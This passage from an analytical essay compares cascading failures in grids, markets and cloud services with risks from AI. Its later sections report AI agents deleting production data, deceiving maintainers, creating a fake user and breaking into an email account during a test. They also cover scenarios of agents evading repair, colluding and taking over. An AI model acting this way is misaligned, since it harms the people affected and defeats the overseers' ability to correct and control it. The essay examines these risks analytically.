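Recovery usually took far longer than collapse. Spain needed 16 hours to restore the power it had lost in 32 seconds. The Flash Crash is the exception, because a price has no parts to repair and can recover as soon as buyers return. A grid or a cloud service has to restart in a weakened state. Power Peak Digest reports that the first attempts to restart parts of the Iberian grid failed and that some lines tripped repeatedly. Microsoft's servers also failed again when engineers brought them back online.

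### Patterns and their exceptions

Every case in the table had a latent fault, but systems that never have an accident have latent faults too. A cascade also does not need a latent fault. In the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, the exchanges' well-known rule for forced sales was enough to drive the main loop.

Engineers often look first for a recent change. That would have been the right place to start at Knight, CrowdStrike and the FAA, but Ohio's trees had been growing for years and Microsoft's defect was more than three months old. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators to name up to three common causes of their outages. For network outages, 41 per cent of 122 respondents named mistakes in settings or in managing changes. For outages of IT systems and software, 51 per cent of 74 respondents named such mistakes and 53 per cent named faults in the software itself. Looking for the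 latest change is therefore a good first step, but undoing it before understanding the fault can make things worse, as it did at Knight.

Planned maintenance is another common trigger. According to the International Energy Agency, work on high-voltage lines set off an outage that affected more than two million customers on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula in September 2025.

Before several of the failures, people missed or discounted warnings, including the phone calls in Ohio and the 97 emails at Knight. Other failures came without warning. For example, CrowdStrike's missing input had no effect for almost five months, so better monitoring of customers' computers would not have found it.

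In all five cascades, a safeguard helped spread the damage. Relays disconnected lines, generators disconnected themselves, and trading firms paused their programs. Failover removed working capacity at Amazon and overloaded working capacity at Microsoft. Most of these safeguards protected one part of a system by withdrawing it, which left the other parts worse off. The pattern is weaker in the Flash Crash, where the regulators' staff doubted that the pauses played a dominant role, and at Amazon, where failover worsened an outage that was already hours old.

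The failures that stayed inside one firm also don't fit the pattern. Knight and PocketOS both needed more safeguards, since Knight had no limit on its total orders and PocketOS had no recent backup stored elsewhere.

A safeguard can also cause an outage by itself. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, the share of data centre outages that operators blamed on fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points. Donnellan and colleagues think accidental activation may be part of the reason. The question got only 96 answers, so the rise amounts to about six outages.

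### Normal accidents and ordinary mistakes

Spain's blackout fits Perrow's theory best, because it had unforeseen side effects and left no time to act. The Flash Crash and Amazon's outage also fit, since both involved unforeseen interactions between programs that mostly followed their rules.

CrowdStrike and Knight made ordinary mistakes that a simple test or check would probably have caught. PocketOS's failure needs no theory of complexity either.

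The other three are harder to classify. In Ohio, the combination of dead alarms, a misleading computer model and failing lines resembles Three Mile Island, but trimming the trees would have kept the first three main lines in service. Microsoft's failure required several conditions at once, though a realistic load test on a machine with many cores might have revealed the defect. The FAA's network failed when three elements combined, but only after a technician forced through a change that had already failed once.

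Of 98 data centre managers who had suffered an outage with some impact, 87 per cent said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, up seven percentage points from the year before. Hindsight probably inflates this figure. But if the managers are right, at most 13 per cent of these outages were normal accidents in Perrow's strict sense, and that 13 per cent must also include bad luck.

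Donnellan and colleagues also report that outages come less often from a single point of failure and more often from interactions between systems. This is compatible with the managers' answers, because people can sometimes prevent an interaction they could not have foreseen. For example, a separate backup protects data against many kinds of accident, including ones nobody has thought of.

### What stops a cascade

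Shedding load works if it relieves whatever is driving the cascade. It could have saved most of the grid in 2003, and limiting incoming work helped Amazon to recover. In Spain, however, shedding load made the overvoltage worse. ENTSO-E's panel therefore recommends modernising automatic defence plans to account for fast voltage changes.

Isolation protects the healthy part of a system but often leaves the rest worse off. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, apart from a very short one in a small area of south-west France. But once the lines to France had disconnected, Spain and Portugal could get no more help from the larger grid. In the Flash Crash, isolation cut sellers off from buyers in other markets, which may have contributed to the crash.

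Staged release would have helped with CrowdStrike's file, whose defect appeared immediately, but probably not with Microsoft's update. Companies also have to consider defects from outside. Of 310 operators surveyed by the Uptime Institute, only 39 per cent said their risk assessments covered systemic risks from other companies, while 83 per cent said the assessments covered their own data centre operations.

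A pause can help when the trouble is a brief shortage of buyers or sellers. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, studied the US limits on individual share prices for the SEC. They found that after a pause, prices returned to the range allowed before it, which suggests that many of the shortages were temporary. But some of those prices might have recovered without a pause. They also found no reduction in cancelled trades compared with the simpler pauses that the limits replaced.

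### China's four-day circuit breaker

A trading pause can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300 share index fell 45 per cent in three months the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes what happened next. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 13:12, and trading halted for 15 minutes. It resumed, then stopped for the day at 13:33. On 7 January the market opened at 9:30, halted at 9:42 and closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after reopening, so investors could trade for only roughly 13 minutes. By then, share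 prices had fallen 12 per cent in Shanghai and 15 per cent in Shenzhen since 31 December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

Economists call the likely mechanism the magnet effect. An investor who wants to sell 1,000 shares over a day can normally do it in small lots. If she expects the market to close within minutes, she has a reason to sell all 1,000 immediately. When many investors do this, their sales push the index towards the threshold that triggers the closure.

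Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of index futures. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but ordinary volatility did not rise and the price was no more likely to fall from one moment to the next. They found no such relationship in a period without the circuit breaker, even though the index moved far enough then to have triggered it. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the threshold, while the supply of standing offers hardly changed.

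*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) does predict a sharp rise in volatility near a threshold, and reports data that support it. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because Jian and colleagues removed sudden jumps from their measure of volatility.

Two days of halts are not much evidence, and not every analysis of the Chinese data finds a magnet effect. The regulator's spokesman said that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

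The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made matters worse. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about 2 per cent would close the market for the day, so investors had good reason to fear being unable to sell. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, and none of the American halts of March 2020 led to a second one on the same day.

### How often disturbances stay small

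The cases in the table are all failures that grew, so records of routine market halts give a better idea of what safeguards normally do. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), prices of US shares and funds reached their limits 97,195 times that year. About 89 per cent of these episodes ended within 15 seconds, without a pause. The others led to 10,763 pauses, or 37 on a typical day, but no crash like that of 2010 followed.

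Safeguards helped to spread all five cascades in the table, but when a safeguard acts, it very rarely starts a cascade. An engineer who looked only at these five cascades might remove safeguards that prevent far more trouble than they cause.

However, the halts do not happen independently. On nine days out of ten in 2025 there were at most about 75, compared with 1,278 on 24 August 2015. A safeguard can work well on thousands of ordinary days and still do harm on a day when many copies of it act at once.

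Most data centre outages stay small as well. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, half of 754 operators said they had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years. Only a tenth of those rated their worst outage serious or severe. Since the question covered only each operator's worst outage, the share of all outages that stay small must be higher still.

### Are large failures becoming more common?

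The share of operators reporting an outage fell from 74 per cent in 2020 to 50 per cent in 2025. But the Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) reports that the total number of outages is still rising, while the rate per data centre or per megawatt falls. If the number of data centres grew by 10 per cent a year and the outage rate at each fell by 5 per cent, the public would see 4.5 per cent more outages every year, even though each owner would see an improvement.

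Donnellan and colleagues also count outages reported in the news or on social media. Severe outages fell from about 14 of 119 (12 per cent) in 2024 to about 9 of 122 (7 per cent) in 2025, a difference that could easily be chance. Outages in the next most serious category rose from about 23 to 33. These counts depend on which outages get publicity, and the report's figures are inconsistent. It estimates 15 to 20 serious or severe outages in most years, but its percentages imply about 41 in 2025.

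There is somewhat better evidence that big outages are getting longer. The share of publicly reported outages lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years in a row. Donnellan and colleagues attribute this partly to damaged fibre and undersea cables, which take a long time to repair.

The number of pauses in US share trading rose by 22 per cent in 2025, mainly because of smaller companies. Among roughly 1,000 large companies, the average fell from about 0.8 pauses a day to 0.4.

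Power transmission outages in North America have become shorter and less severe, according to NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025). NERC, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that they also performed reliably in 2025, but with less margin for error (American Public Power Association, 2026). Unplanned outages at conventional power plants rose to 9.2 per cent, from the usual 7 to 8 per cent. Twice, data centres suddenly cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW. The grid absorbed both drops, but a larger one could cause serious trouble by leaving the grid with too much generation.

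Averages can also hide the risk from rare events. In WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the grid in western North America, the quarter's severity score was the highest on the chart, and one large event accounted for most of it.

The largest failures are too rare for these records to show a trend. Europe had gone more than 20 years without a blackout as severe as the one in Spain and Portugal. If such blackouts used to happen once every 20 years on average, any given decade had a 61 per cent chance of passing without one. If they now happen twice as often, the chance is still 37 per cent, so even a decade without one would be weak evidence that the risk had not doubled.

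## Does AI magnify old weaknesses or bring a new kind of risk?

Of the nine failures in the table, only the deletion at PocketOS involved an AI agent. Using the other eight to predict how AI will fail takes an argument, and people seldom spell it out. It goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier automated systems failed because their parts were tightly coupled, because many copies shared a defect, or because people made changes in haste.
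2. Companies are putting AI into the same systems, where it adds speed, scale and uniformity.
3. Speed tightens coupling, uniformity spreads defects, and scale increases the damage.
4. AI will therefore make these failures more frequent or more severe.
5. AI's risks are therefore larger versions of known ones.

The step to the fourth statement is an ordinary, sound inference from cause to effect. A shared defect disables a server and its backup whether the defect is in a security program or a language model. The prediction could still be wrong, for example if AI also finds and removes enough latent faults to offset the harm.

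The fifth statement is stronger because it implies that AI will not also fail in other ways. That conclusion assumes, by analogy, that AI resembles relays and trading programs in every respect that affects how it fails. Someone who has driven only cars can infer that a heavy lorry will take longer to stop on ice, but their experience would not suggest that the lorry can also jackknife, with its trailer swinging round against the cab.

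### AI as an amplifier

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the analogy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They cite the Flash Crash, which led to new circuit breakers, and expect dangerous uses of AI to prompt new rules in the same way.

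Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect that dangerous behaviour will appear early. Before an organisation trusts a system with important decisions, it tries the system on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. Few tasks need superhuman speed, and for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the rest. They also think that adoption in dangerous areas lags decades behind invention, which leaves time to learn.

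The agent at PocketOS got its power from a token that somebody had left accessible, rather than earning it in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires, and that would have prevented the deletion. But their argument about trust describes careful organisations, and a single careless one is enough for an agent to get power it hasn't earned.

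Their version of the magnifier view also differs from the argument from precedent. Because they expect slow adoption, they doubt that AI will quickly add much scale to critical systems. When they call AI an "amplifier of existing instabilities", they mostly mean inequality, lost jobs and weakened democracy, not outages.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is more pessimistic, although he too starts by comparing AI to older technology. He argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) that AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. Many are too opaque for their operators to understand, and they can act faster than the nuclear plants Perrow studied. A human supervisor may not help, because people get used to approving whatever the machine proposes. Maas cites the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. He concludes that many uses of AI may be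 even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

He allows for exceptions, which make his argument easier to test than Perrow's. A court that uses a program's advice on sentencing acts slowly enough for someone to notice errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved wants safety and has a reason to share lessons. Neither condition holds on a battlefield, where two sides' automated weapons might react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, also applies Perrow's framework to AI. Both papers share the framework's main weakness, which is how hard it is to refute.

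In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada use game theory to study how AI affects three old weaknesses of the financial system: heavy borrowing, shortages of ready money, and the difficulty of seeing what others owe. AI makes these worse by processing information better, relying on common data and acting faster. It also strengthens strategic complementarities, where an action becomes more worthwhile the more others take it, as withdrawing money does in a bank run. Programs that detect this sooner will also withdraw sooner, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours, without any program malfunctioning.

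In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2019), Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann expect AI to create new "tail risks", meaning rare but extreme losses, as well as amplify existing ones. One reason they give is that a program searching for profit may find gaps in the rules that no person had noticed, and will keep searching after regulators close them.

### What a relay cannot do

The relay on Ohio's Sammis–Star line compared a measurement with a setting. If an engineer had disabled it, it would not have looked for another way to disconnect the line. An AI agent can pursue a goal through steps nobody specified in advance, change those steps when someone interferes, and look for ways around limits placed on it.

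A safeguard can be much less effective against an agent that searches for a way through than against accidental faults. Suppose it stops 99 per cent of accidental faults, each of which follows a single path. Each fault then has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. An agent that can try 100 different paths, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

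Some older failures seemed hard to fix. Amazon's overload in 2025 continued for hours after engineers restored the missing address. But once they limited the incoming work, the queues emptied, and no part of the system sent requests by another route. An AI agent assigned to renew the same leases might have looked for a way around the limit.

Some evidence suggests that agents behave like this. Hochstein cites the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described another case in Toronto in November 2026. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainers stood in its way, Christiano said, the agent lied to them, covered its tracks, created a false user to argue on its behalf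 and broke into a maintainer's email. This is a secondhand account of a single test, so it cannot show how often agents do such things. But it describes an agent switching methods when people blocked it, which neither a relay nor a trading program like Power Peg could do.

A defender of the magnifier view can reply that automated systems have always faced human attackers, who pursue goals and adapt. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall the early internet, when worms spread between computers and 15-year-olds brought down large shopping sites. Software makers improved their testing and repairs and paid people who reported flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan think the same defences will work whether an AI system has bad goals or a person misuses it.

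This is a good reply, and it means the best precedents for an agent that resists control may be burglaries rather than blackouts. But the reply assumes that defenders can keep up with the attacker. Human attackers are about as clever as defenders, work at the same speed, and can go to prison.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how a cascade might end with people permanently losing control. He previously led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and now heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on the same problem.

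His argument begins with training, which tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own ends would also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Its score would not distinguish it from a system that shared its makers' aims. If testers favoured systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy would become the best way to gain influence.

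At first, influence-seeking systems would do useful work. As people handed over more tasks, society would at some point become unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". From then on, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave well, because they could gain more from the collapse than from the existing order. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might trigger the collapse. A few systems would fail, the disruption would put others in situations unlike those they had trained for, and more would fail in turn.

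The collapse would be a cascade much like the others, and Christiano admits that people might not easily tell it from another breakdown of a complex system. For him, the key difference from a normal accident is that the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them. Repair crews after the Ohio blackout had to deal with damaged equipment and dead power stations, but not with systems working against them.

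Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He thinks many more goals would lead a system to seek influence than would match what its makers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. The essay makes the danger plausible, but there was no example of it for him to cite.

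### His warning of November 2026

By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling his Toronto audience that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

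A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. These figures are consistent with a 50 per cent chance over three years, which is about 21 per cent a year if the risk is constant, and less in the first year if it rises. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano described, in which a large group of agents inside an AI company takes control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over systems connected to the internet and overthrow the US government.

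Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI takeover on principle. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI takeover has no past cases and no precise model. They call it a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research might establish this. An asteroid strike in 2032 was also a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance, and better measurements later effectively ruled it out.

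This objection weakens Christiano's numbers more than his concern, because without a record or a model, nobody can show that the risk is negligible either. The astronomers paid attention to the asteroid even while its orbit was uncertain.

Slow adoption also gives little protection here, because the scenario begins inside an AI company, which can use its newest models without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust them. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise concede in their follow-up essay that people who misuse AI do not have to go through organisations' slow adoption process.

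### Positions that combine the two views

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks to humanity's survival. A decisive risk is an open takeover by an uncontrollable AI. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and the erosion of political and economic institutions, that build up until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This can happen even if the AI systems involved have no goals of their own. It resembles Cook's picture of a system full of latent faults, but on the scale of a whole society.

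Failures can become more dangerous by becoming more frequent, even if none gets worse. If a country needs ten days to recover fully from a major outage, one outage a year leaves it weakened 3 per cent of the time, and one a month leaves it weakened a third of the time. A war or a storm is then about 12 times as likely to come during a recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their concerns roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but they doubt that such risks would threaten humanity's survival.

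In a 2025 report that Darius and colleagues consider the closest to their own study, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. Failed coordination is familiar from earlier automation, but collusion is harder to classify as an old or new risk. Two simple pricing programs can keep prices high by accident, while agents that can plan and talk might also agree to hide what they are doing.

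Darius and colleagues focus on "emergent" behaviour, which arises from the interaction of agents and cannot be explained by looking at any one of them. Emergence is not new either, since the booksellers' programs were a small example of it. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues wrote that no existing agent chose its goals without an overall goal from its developers. That is only partly reassuring, because in the case Christiano described, the testers had given the agent its task and the trouble came from how the agent pursued it.

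*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines normal accident theory with a separate assessment of the risks that come from greater intelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and effects of connecting AI to larger systems, including cascading failures of infrastructure. It stresses that most real cases will mix these causes.

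Hochstein's imagined outage combines old and new risks. It starts with an ordinary fault, and the agents make it worse by persisting. If they make a change every minute and people need ten minutes to understand and undo each one, the people fall 54 changes further behind every hour. This can happen even if the agents aren't hostile and just keep trying to finish their job. Before starting the repair, someone has to cut off the agents' access, which is also an old remedy. That may not be enough if the agents can get their access back.

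### Testing the argument from precedent

These failures are good evidence that AI can fail in old ways. An engineer's typing mistake could have done the same damage as the agent at PocketOS. But eight of the nine cases in the table involved no AI agent, so they cannot rule out problems peculiar to agents.

The four deletions by agents described earlier are more relevant, and in each the harm ended when the agent stopped. But four cases are very few. Even if one in ten serious failures by agents were of a new kind, there would be a 66 per cent chance of seeing none in four. Most of these agents were also much weaker than those Christiano fears.

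The failed systems did not adapt to the people repairing them in any of these cases. Computers with CrowdStrike's file crashed again after a restart, and Microsoft's gateways failed again under the waiting traffic. But each repeated failure had the same cause as the first, so a repair that worked on one computer worked on the next. These cases are strong evidence about older automation, but we can learn little from them about agents that can notice a repair and respond to it.

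Even without AI, automated systems have failed in ways that had no precedent. The blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first of its kind, and engineers who had prepared for a repeat of the Ohio blackout would have relied on the wrong remedy.

The evidence that AI brings a new kind of risk is also incomplete. Tests and security incidents show that agents sometimes deceive people or get around limits, but no public account describes an outage in which an agent kept resisting the repair. An agent that does these things in a test would need to complete many more steps to take over, and one that could manage one or two of them might fail at the rest.

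### When a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind

Whether the Spanish blackout was a new kind of failure depends on how generally one describes it. It was another case of positive feedback, but operators would have had to respond to it very differently than to the Ohio blackout.

For people who have to prepare for failures, it is more useful to ask whether existing remedies still work. By this test, a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind when a remedy that used to work stops working altogether. Suppose a central bank needs two days to arrange emergency loans. If a crisis takes two weeks, the bank can lend in time, and it still could if crises became twice as fast. But if a crisis takes four hours, even very large loans will arrive after it is over.

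Speed can therefore create a different kind of risk, but it did so before modern AI. The Flash Crash and the last minutes of the Ohio cascade were already too fast for people to respond to, and engineers knew to let an automatic device respond instead. AI will make more activities too fast for people, including some for which nobody has built such a device yet.

The effect of scale also has a threshold. In the branching model, a cascade always dies out if each failure causes an average of k = 0.95 others. Suppose AI connects systems more closely and raises k by about a tenth, to 1.05, without changing the mechanism. About one initial failure in 11 then sets off a cascade that grows until it runs out of parts that can fail.

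The most important threshold is whether recovery is possible. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes, which may affect a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential disasters, which make recovery impossible. After almost every failure in this record, people restored the system and changed something to make another failure less likely. The argument that society will learn to handle AI as it learned to handle fast trading holds only if society survives the first big mistake.

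A failure could be unrecoverable even without an AI that has its own goals. Power stations need communications networks to coordinate a restart, and those networks need power. If AI made the two more dependent on each other, and a cascade outlasted the backup batteries and fuel, this familiar mechanism could do damage that lasted for years. So even if AI only magnifies old weaknesses, there would still be reason to worry.

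### Observations that would favour each view

| Observation | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Cutting off an agent's access reliably ends the trouble | Magnifier |
| During a real repair, an agent regains access or hides its changes | New-kind |
| Narrow permissions and separate backups prevent most serious incidents | Magnifier |
| More capable models find more ways around the same limits | New-kind |
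| Agents behave in live systems as they did in tests | Magnifier |
| Agents behave well in tests and differently once they have more power | New-kind |

Such observations require records of what an agent did after somebody tried to stop it, which press reports of deleted databases seldom include. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend requiring companies to report incidents, which would help if the reports included the agents' logs. They also think the speed of adoption is worth tracking. Rapid adoption in dangerous areas would undermine one of their reasons for confidence, though it would not show that AI systems pursue goals of their own.

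A rise in incidents would not settle whether AI magnifies old weaknesses or brings a new kind of risk. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, which is compatible with either view. A quiet period would not settle it either. Maas thinks there may be few warnings because nobody can recognise a near miss in an opaque system. Christiano also expects few, because if people deal successfully with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before the disaster.

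Waiting to see whether Christiano's forecast comes true is also a slow way to learn. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk of takeover is 10 per cent and that it is practically zero. After a year without a takeover, she should still give the higher figure a 47 per cent chance of being right. If the higher figure were instead 50 per cent over three years, three years without a takeover would lower her confidence in it from 50 to 33 per cent. She could learn more from a single clear case of an agent resisting repair, or from a long series of repairs that capable agents had the chance to resist but did not.

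### Remedies

People who hold the magnifier view want to limit the damage from failures and make recovery easier, which Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. Besides least privilege, they recommend circuit breakers, reversible actions and early warning systems. In the follow-up, they single out schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. Maas would loosen the coupling between AI systems, limit their speed and autonomy outside the conditions they were designed for, and encourage companies to use different designs.

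Danielsson and Uthemann propose that financial authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to private firms' systems, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically. This conflicts with Maas's advice, because direct connections tighten the coupling and an error in the authorities' system could spread to every firm at once. But if a crisis takes only minutes, a loosely connected authority may learn of it too late.

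People who think AI brings a new kind of risk consider it dangerous to wait for a failure and learn from it. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He estimates this would take at least some months and possibly six to 12. Otherwise, if a company slowed down because its models had become dangerous, a rival could steal its methods and carry on. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, and he admits that few people share this view.

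Security alone would not make the models safe. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) under control. Using several approaches together should improve the odds, but if they share a weakness, the improvement will be smaller than if they failed independently.

Many of these measures would help on either view. A company that limits what its agents can reach is safer from careless deletions and from an agent that resists control. The two sides disagree most about who should have access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want it widely available, partly so that defenders can use it and partly because a few dominant models would give everyone the same weaknesses. They accept that wide access might make a superintelligence harder to control.

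They also doubt that restrictions can achieve much. In their follow-up, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, competitors could catch up during a pause of six to 12 months unless they paused too. Christiano replies that continuing to improve the algorithms does not secure a lead either, because the companies cannot stop others from stealing their discoveries.
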